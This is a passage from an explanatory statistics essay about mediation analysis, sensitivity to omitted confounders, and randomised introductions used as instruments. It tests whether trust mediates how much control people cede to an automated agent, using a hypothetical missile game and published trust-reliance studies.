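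Imai and colleagues tried the method on an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report made students less tolerant of the Klan, apparently by making them more concerned about public order. The indirect effect would change sign only if ρ were below −0.68, although its confidence interval would include zero once ρ fell to about −0.49. The most obvious omitted factor was political ideology, which probably makes ρ positive and so would not threaten the conclusion. But in the missile game, enthusiasm and general caution both create the kind of correlation that exaggerates mediation.

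The data contain no information about the true value of ρ, so the analysis can only show what would have to be true for a result to be wrong. It also covers only factors that existed before people got their agent. It doesn't cover workload, for example, which a poor agent increases and which may then affect both trust and control. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* compares several methods on simulated data and finds that all of them are biased when a shared cause of the mediator and the outcome is left out, especially if that cause arises after the assignment.

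### Using a randomised introduction as an instrument

Another approach is to leave the agent alone and use a randomised introduction as an instrument for trust. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the players hear that the agent did well in earlier tests, and this raises their trust by 0.8 points and the control they cede by 4 percentage points. If the introduction works only through trust, each point of trust makes people cede

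4 / 0.8 = 5 percentage points

more control. Enthusiasts are about equally common among players who heard the introduction and players who didn't, so they can't produce this result. If trust had no effect on control, as in the example with the enthusiasts, the introduction would still raise trust by 0.8 points but would leave control unchanged. An instrument can therefore distinguish two situations that look identical in a mediation analysis.

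The result also gives a new estimate of how much of the agent's effect passes through trust. The 70% agent raised trust by 1.5 points. If each point of trust adds 5 percentage points, trust accounts for 7.5 of the 24 percentage points. This assumes that a point of trust gained from an introduction has the same effect as a point gained by watching the agent hit missiles, which may not be true.

Using the assigned agent as the instrument, an approach that Imai and colleagues mention, requires assuming that the agent has no direct effect on control. That is implausible when a worse agent needs more correcting. If the assumption held, dividing the 24-percentage-point difference in control by the 1.5-point difference in trust would give an effect of 16 percentage points per point of trust.

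Emsley, Green and Dunn (2011), in *Designing trials of complex interventions for efficacy and mechanisms evaluation*, point out that the hard part is finding a valid instrument. Körber's introductions don't qualify, because the two groups also had different practice and different reminders about responsibility. Nobody can prove that an introduction works only through trust, but researchers can look for evidence that it doesn't:

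- They can ask players how responsible they feel for the result and whether they know how to take over. A difference between the groups would suggest another route. Differences in how closely players watch the agent are harder to interpret, because lower trust could itself make people watch more closely.
- They can give the introduction to players who know the agent so well that it no longer changes their trust. If these players still cede more control, the introduction must work in some other way.
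- They can test a second introduction with different content. If it raises trust by 0.5 points, it should raise control ceded by 2.5 percentage points. A rise of 6 would mean that at least one of the introductions does more than change trust. Matching results would be reassuring but not conclusive, since both could have the same flaw.

Bullock and Green's alternative to conventional mediation analysis uses a similar idea. As Simonsohn describes it, researchers run several manipulations that they expect to change the mediator by different amounts, and use them together as instruments.

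An instrument is *weak* if it barely changes trust. Suppose another introduction really raises trust by 0.1 points and control ceded by 0.5 percentage points, the same 5 to 1 ratio. With 100 players in each group, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.14 and 2.8, so the measured differences could easily be 0.02 and 2 by chance. The estimate would then be 100 percentage points of control per point of trust, which is impossible. A weak instrument also magnifies small violations of the main condition. If one percentage point of the change in control comes from something other than trust, the estimate is too high by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 percentage points per point of trust with the stronger introduction and by 1 / 0.1 = 10 with the weaker one.

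A common rule of thumb is that the effect on trust should be at least 3.2 times its standard error. The stronger introduction meets this, at 5.7 times. But the resulting estimate of 5 still has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to 12, because a change of 4 percentage points is small compared with the differences between players. Detecting a change of that size 80% of the time would take nearly 400 players in each group. Mediation analysis can give a much more precise estimate with the same number of players, but only by assuming that the omitted factors don't exist.

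### Mediation and the weak correlation across people

A significant indirect effect doesn't imply that trust strongly influences reliance, because the indirect effect also depends on how much the agent's reliability changes trust. Trust can therefore carry part of the effect of reliability on reliance even though the correlation between trust and reliance across people averages only 0.15. Suppose the correlation among players with the same agent were 0.15 in the invented experiment. The slope b would be 0.15 × 20 / 1 = 3, and the indirect effect would be 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 percentage points, or 19% of the total effect. With 200 players, researchers would find this slope significant a little over half of the time and could report partial mediation.

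Hussein and colleagues also compared each person with themselves, and a link within individuals can be strong even when the correlation across people is weak.

Averaging can make the link between trust and reliance look much stronger than it is in individual decisions. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people rated their trust after each interaction with an AI adviser, and the researchers grouped the next interactions by that rating. Across these groups, trust correlated with over-reliance at 0.50 to 0.78 and with under-reliance at −0.74 to −0.90. Trust was measured before reliance, as it should be, but these are correlations between averages, which remove most of the differences between individual decisions. If 1,000 decisions were spread evenly over ten levels of trust, a correlation of 0.15 between individual ratings and decisions would become about 0.83 between the ten averages.

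The weak correlation also makes it easier for an omitted factor to account for the mediation findings. The indirect effect disappears when ρ equals the correlation between trust and reliance among people with the same agent. If that correlation is 0.15, an omitted factor that explained 15% of the leftover variation in each would be enough to produce the whole indirect effect. Patton, who reviewed the studies by Chancey and Hussein alongside the correlations, accepts that trust seems to mediate the effect of reliability but thinks this doesn't allow strong conclusions about how trust and reliance are related.
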